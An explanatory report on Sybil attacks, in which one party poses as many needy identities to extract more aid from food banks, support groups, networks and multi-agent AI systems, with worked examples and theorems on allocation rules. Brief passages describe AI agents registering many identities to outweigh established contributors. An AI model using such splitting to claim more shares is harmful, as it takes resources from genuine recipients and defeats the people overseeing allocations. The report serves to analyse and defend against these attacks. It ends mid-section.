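# Sybil attacks that multiply apparently needy identities to extract help

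## What the attack is and why help invites it

In a Sybil attack, one party uses several identities that others take for separate parties. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Computer scientists adopted it in the early 2000s for attacks on networks in which strangers' machines have to rely on one another. The same trick works against anyone who gives out help. People who run a food bank, a benefits office or a file-sharing network have to judge how many parties are asking and how badly off each one is, and one party posing as many needy strangers can collect many shares.

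Impostors joined online support groups for the sick in the 1990s. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, an economic analysis of online settings where people can change their names for free, Friedman and Resnick (2001) retell two cases from a 1998 newspaper report. In one, a woman told an eating-disorder chat group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members discovered she was lying, they drove her out. She then joined other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her. By the last report, she had joined yet another group and was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

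In the other case, someone called Kim, who said she was 15, wrote for months to a group of about 400 parents whose premature babies were, or had been, critically ill. When the deception came out, many parents stopped posting. Members agreed to give a coordinator information confirming that they had premature children, and some newcomers found the suspicion off-putting. Most of those newcomers were presumably the people the group existed to help, so Kim's deception harmed them too.

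### Lying about need and lying about number

A party can attack a helper with either of two lies, or with both. It can lie about need, by claiming to lack something it has or to suffer something it doesn't. It can also lie about number, by posing as more parties than it is.

Kim needed only one account, so a strict limit of one account per person would not have prevented the deception. The psychiatrist Marc Feldman (2000), in *Munchausen by Internet*, described four cases of people who told online groups false stories of illness or crisis, with motives ranging from attention and sympathy to anger and control. Pulman and Taylor (2012), in a later review also titled *Munchausen by Internet*, stress how easy this is, because readers who have only text imagine the rest of the person, partly according to what they would like to find.

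Someone can also lie about the number of people without lying about need. If a food bank gives a weekly parcel to every registered name, a man who really is hungry can register under two names and still tell the staff the truth about his hunger. If a city pays the same sum to every resident, rich or poor, the payment doesn't depend on need, so only the headcount matters.

Real cases often mix genuine and invented need. Pulman and Taylor describe "Helen", who by their account had a real diagnosis of a rare chronic illness, so her own need may have been genuine. She joined an online group for people with the illness and invented a good friend, a boyfriend, and the boyfriend's father and sister, who carried on the story after the boyfriend "died". She also ran two other storylines, one of them about an ailing mother who had lost two children to illness.

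It matters whether an applicant is lying about need or about identity, because a check for one lie usually misses the other. A doctor's letter can show that a patient is ill, but the same patient may have applied last week under another name. A fingerprint scan can show that a woman has not registered before, but she may still have plenty of food. The two lies also reinforce each other. If a couple with one salary register as two households, the split alone makes the second household appear to have no income.

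### Identities held at once and identities used in turn

*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), a paper on market design, distinguishes principals, the real actors, from identities, which are all the allocation procedure can detect. Each identity belongs to exactly one principal, but a principal may own many. An identity is a Sybil identity if its principal already controls another. In this report, the helper is whoever gives out the help, whether a person, a programme, a protocol or an AI agent.

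The deception depended on Helen's characters existing at the same time, because they had to talk about one another. Such casts can get large. The blog kottke.org, in its *posts about Munchausen*, quotes an account of a hoax about a family called Dirr. Someone had apparently invented at least 71 people for it and stolen hundreds of photographs to give them a social life.

As far as the report shows, the woman in the chat rooms used only one identity at a time and dropped each once it had a bad name. Abandoning an identity to escape its bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. Marc Feldman told the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in *virtual munchausen* (1998) that people who fake illness online tend to quit a group when confronted but may show up elsewhere. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011), in a survey of reputation systems, list whitewashing and Sybil attacks as separate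 threats.

Using several identities at once and replacing one identity with another call for different defences. A man who wants three food parcels this week needs three active identities, and a food bank would catch him if it could gather all its recipients in one hall at the same time. A whitewasher, who drops an identity with a bad record and takes a new one, would pass that test because he uses only one identity at a time. He exploits the fact that the helper keeps records by name. To stop him, the helper has to make names hard to replace, or make a new name worth less than an old one with a good record. An attacker can also combine the two methods by running ten identities and replacing each one when it gets a bad record.

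### Two rules for sharing out help

A per-recipient rule gives a share to each identity that the helper recognises. A food bank that gives each recipient a weekly parcel follows such a rule, as does a school that gives a free breakfast to every child on the register. An attacker can get a second parcel from the food bank by registering under a second name.

A worst-off-first rule helps the identity with the least before any other. A neighbour following this rule with a car full of groceries would fill the emptiest household's cupboard until it was level with the next emptiest, and carry on from there. A principal with a full cupboard can register an empty flat as another household, which then gets food before a real family with two tins of beans. How much the principal gains depends on the exact rule and the budget, but the principal's real wealth does not prevent the attack, because it is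 held under a different name.

Some ways of giving don't reward a recipient for splitting into several identities. If a donor matches every pound a recipient puts up, two identities with fifty pounds each draw the same match as one identity with a hundred. But matching gives nothing to a person who has no money. Help for the needy has to respond to what people lack, which exposes it to splitting.

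A helper who wants to do the most good looks for weakness, since a meal means more to someone who hasn't eaten. The same helper will usually make allowances for a short history. A refugee who arrived on Tuesday has no references, through no fault of her own, and refusing her for that would seem perverse. But weakness and a short history are both absences, which are easy to fake. A person can fake poverty just by leaving things out, whereas faking wealth requires showing money, and faking ten years of good conduct more or less requires behaving well for ten years. A short history doesn't even need faking, because the record of an identity created this morning really is blank. In Friedman and Resnick's model, no other player can distinguish a player who takes a new name from someone who has just arrived.

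### Why strangers cannot prove that they are separate

Making applicants prove that they are different people achieves little among strangers. John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which gave the attack its name, showed that without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordinated checks.

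Douceur had computer networks in mind. Suppose a computer stores copies of a file on five unfamiliar machines so that no single failure can destroy the file. If the five are really one machine, one failure can destroy every copy. The computer's only information about the others comes from the messages they send. Douceur assumes that every message from an honest participant arrives and that nobody can jam the network, so his negative result does not depend on an especially powerful attacker.

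In that position, the only direct way for two parties to show that they are two is to do something that one party could not do alone. Douceur considers tests of three resources:

- **Communication.** The tester broadcasts a request and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short interval.
- **Storage.** The tester sends each identity a large block of unique data that cannot be compressed, and later asks for excerpts to confirm that each identity still holds its block.
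- **Computation.** The tester sets each identity its own puzzle, which takes many attempts to solve but almost no time to check.

Each test limits how many identities a party can support, but the limit depends on how much of the resource the party has. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. Suppose that participant has an old phone that solves the puzzle in one minute, and an attacker has a server a hundred times as fast. The server solves a hundred puzzles in that minute, so the attacker passes for a hundred participants. Making the puzzle twice as hard doesn't help. If the tester allows two minutes, the attacker still passes for a hundred. If the limit stays at one minute, the phone fails and the attacker still passes for fifty.

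A test of resources is worse for a helper than for a file network, because the applicant with an old phone is quite likely the one who most needs the help. The test therefore favours applicants in roughly the opposite order to their need.

If the tester examines identities one after another, a single machine can take every test in turn and present an unlimited number of identities. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep demanding excerpts of the stored data indefinitely. But they work only if the data fills most of the applicant's disk, which leaves little room for anything else.

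Requiring introductions from existing members does not solve the problem either. Suppose a network admits anyone whom three accepted identities vouch for. A group that gets three identities in, through three colluders or enough computing power, can then vouch for as many invented ones as it likes. And if members check identities at different times, even a party with the weakest machine can present one identity to one set of members and another to the next, and collect enough endorsements for each.

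For the tests to work, all parties would need nearly identical resources, everyone would have to check all identities at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of bad participants in the whole system. Douceur thinks no large network could realistically meet these conditions. He accepts that some systems could tolerate an attacker who counts as a few parties instead of one. He also accepts an authority as a solution, and notes that many systems already rely on one implicitly, for instance when they identify machines by network addresses that a central body allocates. But a helper who relies on an authority can miss people without papers, who are often among those the help is for.

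Later work suggests that everyday substitutes for a resource test are weaker than their price implies. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that require something like a phone number for each account. One number can often verify several accounts, so the attacker spreads the cost. At published prices for phone verification, assuming one number per account overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Raising the price of numbers can burden honest participants more than attackers, because a person with one account pays the whole increase. Capping the number of accounts per phone number avoids this, but a family that shares a phone would have to buy more numbers.

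With AI agents, an extra identity costs almost nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the attack as one agent posing as many counterparties, for example by registering several times with the same identity service. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for a knowledge base that agents maintain, gives every new identity the smallest possible weight, but acknowledges that an adversary who starts enough agents could still outweigh established contributors.

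### Leakage and exclusion error

A helper who cannot tell a fake stranger from a real one has to treat them alike. This can lead to leakage, in which help reaches parties who are not entitled to it, or to exclusion error, in which someone entitled to help is refused it or loses it. Genuine newcomers, who are real and separate parties with no history in the system, are most at risk of exclusion.

*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Michal Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) describes the problem in file sharing. Always serving strangers makes it easy for newcomers to join, but also for whitewashers. Always refusing them removes the benefit of whitewashing but keeps newcomers away. Any fixed level of generosity will be too low when most strangers are honest and too high when most are not. The paper proposes adjusting generosity according to how strangers as a group have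 recently behaved.

Charging for entry involves the same trade-off. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter the rich from misbehaving and starting again under a new identity will keep the poor out, and that even the best available fee will often exclude some honest people while failing to deter the wealthiest cheats. Making newcomers accept worse treatment for a while works like an entry fee. Identity checks require no fee, but Friedman and Resnick doubt that a support forum for people with AIDS could function without some guarantee of anonymity. Large programmes face this trade-off too. *'Ghost Students' using AI to apply for student loans with stolen identities*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that fraud checks on American student aid are burdening the most vulnerable genuine students.

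A kind helper should not simply put up with leakage. When the budget is fixed, a parcel that goes to an invented family is one that a real family doesn't get, so enough leakage also excludes real families. Leakage is easier for a helper to see than exclusion. An audit can find duplicate names in the register, but a parent who read the rules of the premature-baby group and decided not to join left no record to count.

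## What proofs say about splitting under different allocation rules

How much a principal gains by splitting depends on how the helper divides the budget. For some common rules, the gain can be found with simple arithmetic. For wider families of rules, economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about whether any rule in the family is Sybil-proof, meaning that no principal gains by using more than one identity. A rule that gives nobody anything is Sybil-proof, but it is harder to determine how much help a Sybil-proof rule can give, and to whom.

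### Equal shares

If a helper divides a budget equally among N identities, a principal who controls m of them gets m/N of the budget. For example, if four people share 60 units, each gets 15. If one of them registers three extra names, each of the seven identities gets about 8.6 units. The person with four names then collects about 34.3 units, and the other three people each lose about 6.4.

Each additional name adds less than the one before, but it always adds something. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, point out that when names are free, no number of them is optimal. If everyone plays this way, the game has no equilibrium, because each party always wants one more name. A small charge may not deter splitting. For example, with a prize of 10, three other identities and a charge of 0.1 per name, a second name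 raises a party's net payoff from 2.4 to 3.8.

Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, states the same arithmetic as a theorem about software agents that compete for a limited number of permitted actions. The theorem assumes N agents, M principals who control them, and an allocation rule that ignores who controls which agent. If the rule serves all agents equally, a principal with m agents gets m/N of the actions, and a principal with all the agents but one gets a share that approaches the whole as N grows. Fernandez also states that no rule that ignores who controls the agents can guarantee that every principal's share will differ from an equal share, 1/M, by less than the gap between m/N and 1/M. With twelve agents and three principals, one of whom controls eight agents, that gap is a third of the actions.

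Fernandez adds up equal shares to get m/N, then argues that a rule that ignores control cannot correct for it. The theorem covers every rule that ignores control, but the proof derives m/N only for equal shares. This gap is easy to close. In any division among the N agents, the m best-served agents together hold at least m/N of the total. Since the rule ignores control, it would produce the same division if a single principal owned exactly those m agents. So for every such rule, there is some pattern of ownership under which a principal with m agents gets at least m/N of the total.

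The paper also proves that no rule that ignores control can both come close to equal shares per principal and make splitting pointless. This adds little, because such rules cannot come close to equal shares anyway. Splitting can be made pointless without near-equal shares, but only at a great sacrifice.

Fernandez's remedy is a quota for each principal, shared by all its agents. In a simulation with eight Sybil agents and four honest ones, a cap on each agent and a round-robin queue both let the attacker take 0.667 of the actions, twice the fair share of 0.333. With sixteen Sybil agents, the attacker took 0.80. Under the quota per principal, the attacker's share stayed at 0.333 throughout. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the remedy much, because the quota mechanism starts with a correct list of who controls which agents. A helper with that list would have no Sybil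 problem, and in practice limits per principal work only as well as the identity checks behind them.

### A worked case of helping the worst off first

A rule that helps the worst-off first can give a false identity more than a real one, whereas equal division gives both the same amount.

Suppose a helper has 60 units to hand out. Three genuine recipients hold 0, 10 and 20 units, and an attacker holds 50. Under a worst-off-first rule, everyone who gets help ends up at the same level. If that level is L, the amounts needed to raise each recipient to L must add up to 60.

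If everyone is honest, the three genuine recipients need L, L − 10 and L − 20. These add up to 3L − 30, which must equal 60, so L is 30. The recipients get 30, 20 and 10. The attacker already has 50, which is above the level, so they get nothing.

Now the attacker registers one false identity that holds nothing. Two identities start from 0, so the sum becomes L + L + (L − 10) + (L − 20) = 4L − 30. Setting this equal to 60 gives L = 22.5. The false identity gets 22.5, and the genuine recipients get 22.5, 12.5 and 2.5, or 37.5 in all.

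With three empty false identities, four identities start from 0. The 60 in help raises the five poorest identities to L = 14, since 5L − 10 = 60. The recipient with 20 is already above that level and gets nothing. Each false identity gets 14, so the attacker collects 42. The genuine recipients get 14, 4 and 0, a total of 18 instead of the 60 they would have received without the false identities.

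| Empty false identities | Final level | Attacker gets | Genuine recipients get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 + 12.5 + 2.5 = 37.5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 35 | 17.5 + 7.5 + 0 = 25 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 | 14 + 4 + 0 = 18 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 54.5 | 5.5 + 0 + 0 = 5.5 |

Three extra names gain the attacker 42 units under this rule, compared with 19.3 under equal shares. An identity that holds nothing is always among the first to receive aid, so it never gets less than an equal share of the budget, and it gets more whenever some of the real recipients hold something. Two false identities are enough to take all the aid from the recipient who holds 20 units. With three, aid to the poorest recipient, whom the rule is meant to protect, falls from 30 units to 14.

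The attacker in this example lies about need as well as number, since the false identities are empty and the 50 units are held under another name. Checking each identity's wealth would not solve the problem, even if the helper could see exactly what each one holds and the attacker had to put all 50 units somewhere visible. Suppose the attacker registers as five identities with 10 units each. The recipient with 20 drops out again, and the other seven identities hold 60 units in total. Adding the helper's 60 makes 120, so each of the seven ends at 17.1. The attacker's five identities get 7.1 each, or 35.7 together, which is more than half the budget, even though every statement about wealth was true. The check would have to add up holdings across identities, which again requires knowing who controls them.

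### Dividing by claims

Some rules for dividing a scarce sum don't reward splitting. Economists study them in claims problems, where people's claims add up to more than the sum available, as when a firm goes bankrupt. The survey *Claims Problems (2014)* dates the formal study of these problems to O'Neill's paper *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982).

Say there are 100 units to divide, and Ruth has a claim of 100 while Omar has a claim of 50. Three standard rules treat them differently:

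- **Equal awards** pays everyone the same amount, but nobody more than their claim. Ruth and Omar get 50 each.
- **Proportional division** pays everyone the same fraction of their claim. The claims total 150, so everyone gets two thirds, which is 66.7 for Ruth and 33.3 for Omar.
- **Equal losses** makes everyone fall short by the same amount, but never pays less than zero. The shortfall is 50, so each loses 25, and Ruth gets 75 while Omar gets 25.

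Now Ruth assigns half her claim to an accomplice or a false name. This leaves three identical claims of 50, so each receives 33.3 under all three rules.

| Rule | Ruth with one claim of 100 | Ruth with two claims of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 50 | 66.7 |
| Proportional division | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Equal losses | 75 | 66.7 |

Ruth gains money by splitting her claim under equal awards, loses money under equal losses, and receives the same amount either way under proportional division. The table, read from right to left, also shows that two people with claims of 50 each would gain by merging their claims under equal losses.

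O'Neill proved that the proportional result is no accident. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, give the theorem with its conditions. The key requirement is that neither pooling several claims nor dividing one among new claimants, who may be fictitious, ever changes the total award on those claims. Proportional division is the only rule that satisfies this along with four other conditions:

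- Symmetry: the division doesn't depend on the claimants' names.
- Continuity: small changes in the claims don't cause jumps in the awards.
- Efficiency: the claimants get the whole sum whenever their claims exceed it.
- Independence of dummies: people with a claim of zero make no difference to anyone else.

Suppose the sum to be divided and the total of all claims are fixed. If merging claimants changes nothing, we can merge everyone except Ruth into one claimant, so her award depends only on the size of her own claim. Let g(c) be the award on a claim of size c. If splitting a claim changes nothing either, then g(a) + g(b) must equal g(a + b) for any two parts a and b. The only continuous functions that satisfy this are straight lines through zero, so everyone gets the same fraction of their claim.

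Later work reaches the same rule in other ways. *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims* (2022) mentions characterisations by Chun (1988) and de Frutos (1999) that also centre on resistance to manipulation. In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) study a wider manipulation, in which a group tries to raise its total by moving claims among its members, as a principal could do with the names it controls.

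*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) shows how far a helper can favour small claims without rewarding splitting, for a family of rules that meet three consistency requirements. Any two claimants would divide their joint award in the same way if the others left. If the sum turns out larger than expected, the helper can divide the extra among the unmet parts of the claims and reach the same result as by starting afresh. If it turns out smaller, the helper can treat the awards already announced as the new claims and still reach that result. The rules in this family that treat equal claims equally can be ordered from equal awards, which favours small claims most, through proportional division, to equal losses, which favours large claims most. Claimants never gain by splitting under proportional division or any rule between it and equal losses, and they never gain by merging under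 proportional division or any rule between it and equal awards. Proportional division is the only rule with both properties. A helper who chooses from this family and wants to rule out gains from splitting therefore cannot favour small claims more than proportional division does.

Outside the family, whether splitting helps can depend on how scarce the money is. The Talmud rule, which economists reconstructed from an ancient case about three widows, behaves like equal awards when the sum is less than half the total claims and like equal losses when it is more. Zumer and colleagues report that splitting cannot increase what claimants receive above the halfway point, and merging cannot increase it below that point. With 100 units, Ruth gets 75 under this rule, and splitting would cut that to 66.7. With only 50 units, she gets 25, and splitting would raise it to 33.3. Splitting can therefore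 help a claimant under this rule when a charity can meet only a small part of the need.

### Why the theorem on proportional division doesn't protect a helper

O'Neill's theorem applies when a claimant splits a fixed, verified total, as Ruth does when her two claims of 50 add up to the 100 she is owed. It doesn't cover a claimant who invents a new claim. Suppose Omar, who is owed 50, makes up a cousin who is also owed 50. The claims now total 200, everyone gets half of what they claim, and Omar collects 50 instead of 33.3. He would have got the same by claiming 100 in his own name, so under proportional division the gain comes from the extra claim rather than the extra name.

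Courts deal with invented claims by demanding evidence and punishing fraud. Zumer and colleagues show that under proportional division, this reliably induces honest claims only if proving a true claim costs nothing and each false unit costs the claimant at least a full unit. A rule from the Talmud family does better, and works over the widest range of costs of any reasonably smooth rule. But with N claimants, even that rule works only if proving an honest claim costs no more than 1/N of the amount claimed, which is one per cent for a hundred claimants.

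If the helper demands no evidence, the choice of rule may no longer matter. Zumer and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ashlagi and others for claimants who can state any amount up to a common limit. Under any rule that pays out the full sum, treats equal claims equally and never pays a smaller claim more than a larger one, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises gives each claimant an equal share or the limit, whichever is smaller. A principal with m names can exploit this because each name counts as a separate claimant.

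The worst-off-first rule shows especially clearly the difference between dividing a claim and inventing one. Suppose the helper in the earlier example thinks everybody should have 60 units and counts each recipient's shortfall as a claim. The genuine recipients claim 60, 50 and 40, and the attacker, who has 50 units, claims 10. Under equal losses, each genuine recipient receives 30 less than they claim and the attacker loses the whole claim of 10, so the awards are 30, 20, 10 and 0. Worst-off-first gives the same awards, because bringing the three genuine recipients up to a common level leaves them equally far below the target.

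Under equal losses, a claimant never gains by splitting a claim, but the attacker still gained a lot by adding identities. If the attacker divides the claim of 10 into two claims of 5, both still get nothing. An empty false household, however, adds a new claim of 60. Even the attacker who showed all 50 units, spread over five identities, had five claims of 50 instead of one claim of 10. Dividing a debt doesn't change the total owed, whereas each added person increases total claims because everyone is entitled to a full allowance of need.

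Switching to proportional division here would reduce the amount lost to false identities but not eliminate it, and the helper would no longer give priority to the weakest. With claims of 60, 50, 40 and 10, the shares would be 22.5, 18.75, 15 and 3.75. The recipient who had nothing would get 22.5 instead of 30, while the party with 50 units would now get 3.75 for being honest. A false identity with no units would still get 16.4. Proportional division is more useful where the helper can measure a party's total contribution, as with uploads in BitTorrent.

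### Paying out less as the crowd grows

A helper who knows only how many identities have applied can still make splitting unprofitable by shrinking the budget as that number rises. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna call this "pie shrinking with crowding" and work out how much the budget has to shrink.

Suppose names are free and the rule treats all identities alike. Write x(n) for the amount each identity gets when there are n of them. An honest applicant among n gets x(n). If that applicant adds one more name, there are n + 1 identities, and the applicant gets 2x(n + 1). For the extra name not to pay, we need

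2x(n + 1) ≤ x(n).

So each additional identity must at least halve what everybody gets. If the whole budget is R, a single applicant can get at most R. Two applicants can then get at most R/2 each, three at most R/4 each, and n at most R/2^(n−1) each. Multiplying by n gives the most that the helper can pay out in total:

nR/2^(n−1).

With a budget of 1,000, two applicants can still share the full amount. Three can share 750, four can share 500, and five can share 312.5. Ten applicants can share only 19.5, or just under 2 each, and the helper must keep or destroy the other 980.5. With twenty applicants, the total payout is about 0.04.

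The derivation considers only one extra name, but the rule that pays exactly R/2^(n−1) each also makes larger attacks unprofitable. Someone who uses k names instead of one gets k/2^(k−1) times the honest amount. An applicant breaks even with two names and gets three quarters of the honest amount with three, and the total keeps falling as more names are added. The bound is therefore achievable, and Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that no rule in the class pays more.

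They also consider an indivisible item, such as a single wheelchair. Each applicant can have a chance of at most 1/2^(n−1) of getting it, where n is the number of applicants. With ten applicants, nobody gets the wheelchair at least 98% of the time.

No food bank would adopt such a rule, and the result is best read as showing how much is lost when nothing is known about who is behind each name. It assumes that names are free, that all identities are treated alike and that honesty must be the best choice however many others there are. Relaxing any of these assumptions can help. A fee on each name allows larger payouts. If participants know how many real parties there are, some rules pay out close to the full budget in equilibrium, but strangers applying for help rarely know that. Paying in proportion to the money each identity puts up is also Sybil-proof and wastes nothing, but like matched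 donations it favours people who have money.

### Letting applicants bid

*On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) shows that trying to avoid such waste by charging applicants according to how much they say the help is worth to them leaves almost no room for helping anyone but the highest bidder. The paper considers Sybil-proof rules that always give the item away, treat bidders alike, charge nothing to someone who places no value on the item, and make it optimal to bid one's true value whatever others do. The only such rule is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, with ties broken at random.

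The proof starts with large groups. Suppose a rule sometimes lets low bidders win, as a lottery would, and one high bidder faces n low bidders who all bid the same amount. The high bidder can add another low bid under a false name and gain a share of the low bidders' chance of winning at a low price. If the low bidders' combined chance stays above some fixed amount however large the group gets, the extra name is worth roughly that amount divided by n, times the gap between the high and low values. For the false name to be unprofitable, the high bidder's honest payoff must exceed the payoff with one more low bidder by at least this much. Repeating this step for larger and larger groups adds up 1/n + 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + ..., which grows without limit, but the payoff can't exceed the item's finite value. So the low bidders' chance cannot stay above any fixed amount in large groups. The rest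 of the proof shows that lower bidders have no chance in small groups either.

This is a bad result for a helper, because a poor person may badly need the item but be unable to bid much for it. Pan and colleagues consider a milder case, in which event organisers keep ticket prices low so that fans with smaller budgets get a chance. When organisers cap the number of tickets per buyer, resellers use Sybil identities to get around the cap.

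The theorem doesn't extend to several identical items when each bidder wants only one. It also applies only if cheating must never benefit a bidder, even one who knows all the other bids. If cheating only has to be unprofitable on average for a bidder who expects everyone else to be honest, a lottery among all bidders above some threshold can work. Other rules are possible if the helper is willing to leave the item unallocated. One example in the paper gives each bidder a share proportional to the bid, multiplied by 1/2^n, which is much the same shrinking as in Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's bound.

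### Fairness between identities and fairness between principals

*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* studies a mechanism that lets people swap bundles of indivisible goods without money. In a very large market, a single identity hardly affects prices, so it gains almost nothing by misreporting its preferences. The paper shows that the same holds for a principal who controls many identities, if the largest principal's share of all identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows. Ten false names among a million, for example, do little damage. But a principal who keeps a tenth of all names as the market grows can go on profiting if some change in their reports would move prices in their favour. The result assumes that demand responds smoothly to changes in the reports, which may not hold in real markets.

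The same paper, from December 2025, states that fairness between identities doesn't imply fairness between principals. The mechanism guarantees that no identity has justified envy, which means roughly that none would prefer the bundle of another identity that brought no more to the exchange. The paper doesn't prove that this guarantee can fail for principals, but a simple example shows that it can. Anna and Ben both arrive at a food bank with nothing. Anna registers once, Ben registers twice, and each of the three names gets an identical parcel. No identity has justified envy, but Ben goes home with two parcels and Anna with one. An auditor who compares the entries will conclude that the food bank treated everyone equally, unless she knows that two of the names are Ben's and adds up the parcels by person.

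## What proofs say about the cost to newcomers

A helper who can't tell which names belong to the same person can still discourage new names by treating them worse than old ones. This also hurts genuine newcomers, because their names are new too. Friedman and Resnick worked out how much newcomers must lose in a model where people can change names for free.

### The dues-paying model

In each period, players are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each defection lowers the pair's combined payoff by 1. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number of new players arrive, so with α = 0.1 a player stays for ten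 periods on average. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can tell whether a new name belongs to a new player.

If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous period. The average payoff is then 1 per period, minus small losses from mistakes. Whitewashing removes this deterrent, because a defector can get 2 instead of 1, take a new name, and still receive cooperation in the next period.

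Friedman and Resnick's alternative is a strategy called "paying your dues". Veterans cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates but the veteran sometimes defects. A player who breaks these rules has to start again as a newcomer under a new name.

The dues have to cancel the gain from one defection, which is 1. After defecting, a player is still in the game next period with probability 1 − α, now as a newcomer. If the next partner is a veteran who collects dues, the player gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If the next partner is another newcomer, the player misses a chance to collect dues, a loss of 1. Suppose veterans collect dues with probability q. In a large population with few mistakes, the expected loss is

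(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = q(1 − α)(2 − α).

Setting this equal to 1 gives q = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)). At α = 0.1, veterans need to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. The chance that any given player is a veteran facing a newcomer is α(1 − α), so a fraction α/(2 − α) of all moves are defections. Since each of them costs 1, the average payoff is

1 − α/(2 − α).

At α = 0.1 this is 0.947, compared with 1 under permanent names. Entrants bear the entire 5% loss. They expect −0.05 instead of 1 in their first period, while veterans get about 1.06 per period because they collect the dues. Entrants recover roughly half of their first-period loss if they stay for ten periods, and none of it if they need help once and then leave.

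### Why kinder strategies collapse

Punishing newcomers who have done nothing wrong seems wasteful. Players could instead trust every newcomer until someone defects, and then all defect forever. If nobody ever made a mistake, this would produce full cooperation, because nobody would dare to defect first. But a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for good.

Softer versions, in which players punish for only a few periods or collect dues only after a period in which somebody defected, fail for a similar reason. In a large population, somebody slips in almost every period. If 1,000 players each slip 1% of the time, the chance of a period without any slips is less than one in 20,000, so newcomers would almost always pay dues.

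Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large, mistakes are rare and α is below 0.3, no equilibrium does noticeably better than dues. An old name must on average be worth enough more than a new one to stop people from defecting and returning under a new name. Tying newcomers' treatment to the number of players who defected in the previous period would hardly deter anyone, because in a large population one extra defection barely changes that number or the treatment a defector can expect on returning. The least wasteful way to create this gap in value is for veterans to defect against newcomers, because half of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran. Making newcomers play for low stakes at first wastes more, since nobody gains what they lose.

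In this model, a player who changes names loses good entries along with bad ones. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2025) studies players who can erase individual entries, as when a firm persuades a customer to withdraw a bad review. Cooperation then becomes much harder to sustain, because a player can always keep yesterday's record by deleting today's entry, so the player's prospects never get worse. Cooperating means giving up some immediate payoff, so it is worthwhile only if it improves those prospects, which can improve only so far. With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs, a player who values each period at 90% of the one before would cooperate at most 18 times on average, however long they stayed. Pei proves a similar result for players who can add invented entries to a noisy record. A helper who relies on references should therefore ask for all of them, though a person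 who left home in a hurry may not have them all.

### Holding several names at once

In Friedman and Resnick's model, each player plays one match per period under one name. Dues deter whitewashing by cancelling the gain from one defection, but they would be far too small to deter a player from running a second name alongside the first. At α = 0.1, the second name would get −0.05 in its first period and 1.06 in each later one, or about 9.5 over an average stay.

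Waiting periods have the same weakness. If a food bank requires a one-month wait before the first weekly parcel for each new name, a man who registers five names on the same day waits one month and then collects five parcels a week.

### An entry fee for equal shares

Friedman and Resnick don't calculate what it would take to deter several claims on one budget, but the calculation for equal shares is short. Suppose a helper divides a budget B equally among n genuine recipients and charges a fee for each name. One name gets B/n. If a recipient adds a second name, there are n + 1 names, and the two together get 2B/(n + 1). The gain is

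2B/(n + 1) − B/n = B(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)).

The fee must be at least this large. It then deters further names too, since each adds less than the one before. But every genuine recipient also pays it, and it takes (n − 1)/(n + 1) of their share. With a budget of 1,000:

| Genuine recipients | Share | Fee that deters a second name | What each recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 166.7 | 333.3 |
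| 5 | 200 | 133.3 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 81.8 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

Ten recipients keep a total of 182 of the 1,000 after fees. This is still much more than the 19.5 they could share if the helper deterred splitting only by shrinking the budget, and the helper can spend the 818 in fees on something else. But the helper can't return the fees in equal amounts per name, because each false name would then recover its own fee. The helper also needs to know roughly how many people will apply. A fee of 81.8 is too low to deter a second name if only five people apply, and it exceeds each person's share of 50 if twenty apply.

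Refunding the fee later turns it into a deposit. If everybody gets the deposit back, so does the attacker, who only loses the use of the money for a while. The deposit deters false names only if the helper detects some of them and keeps their deposits. If the helper catches one false name in ten, and only after that name has received its share, the deposit must be 818 for the expected loss to match the gain. Honest recipients get the full 818 back unless the helper wrongly accuses them, but they have to come up with 818 before they can receive 100. Friedman and Resnick also point out that a deposit, unlike a plain fee, requires an authority to decide who has misbehaved.

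Helpers can also require applicants to spend time instead of money, in long queues or on tedious forms. Friedman and Resnick call this wasteful because nobody receives the time that applicants give up. In the example, ten people would use up 818 worth of time to get 1,000 worth of help. If an attacker's time is worth half as much as a recipient's, a queue long enough to deter the attacker would take 164 worth of the recipient's time, and no sensible person would join it for a share of 100. An attacker who can automate the forms spends almost no time on them.

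### Rich and poor players

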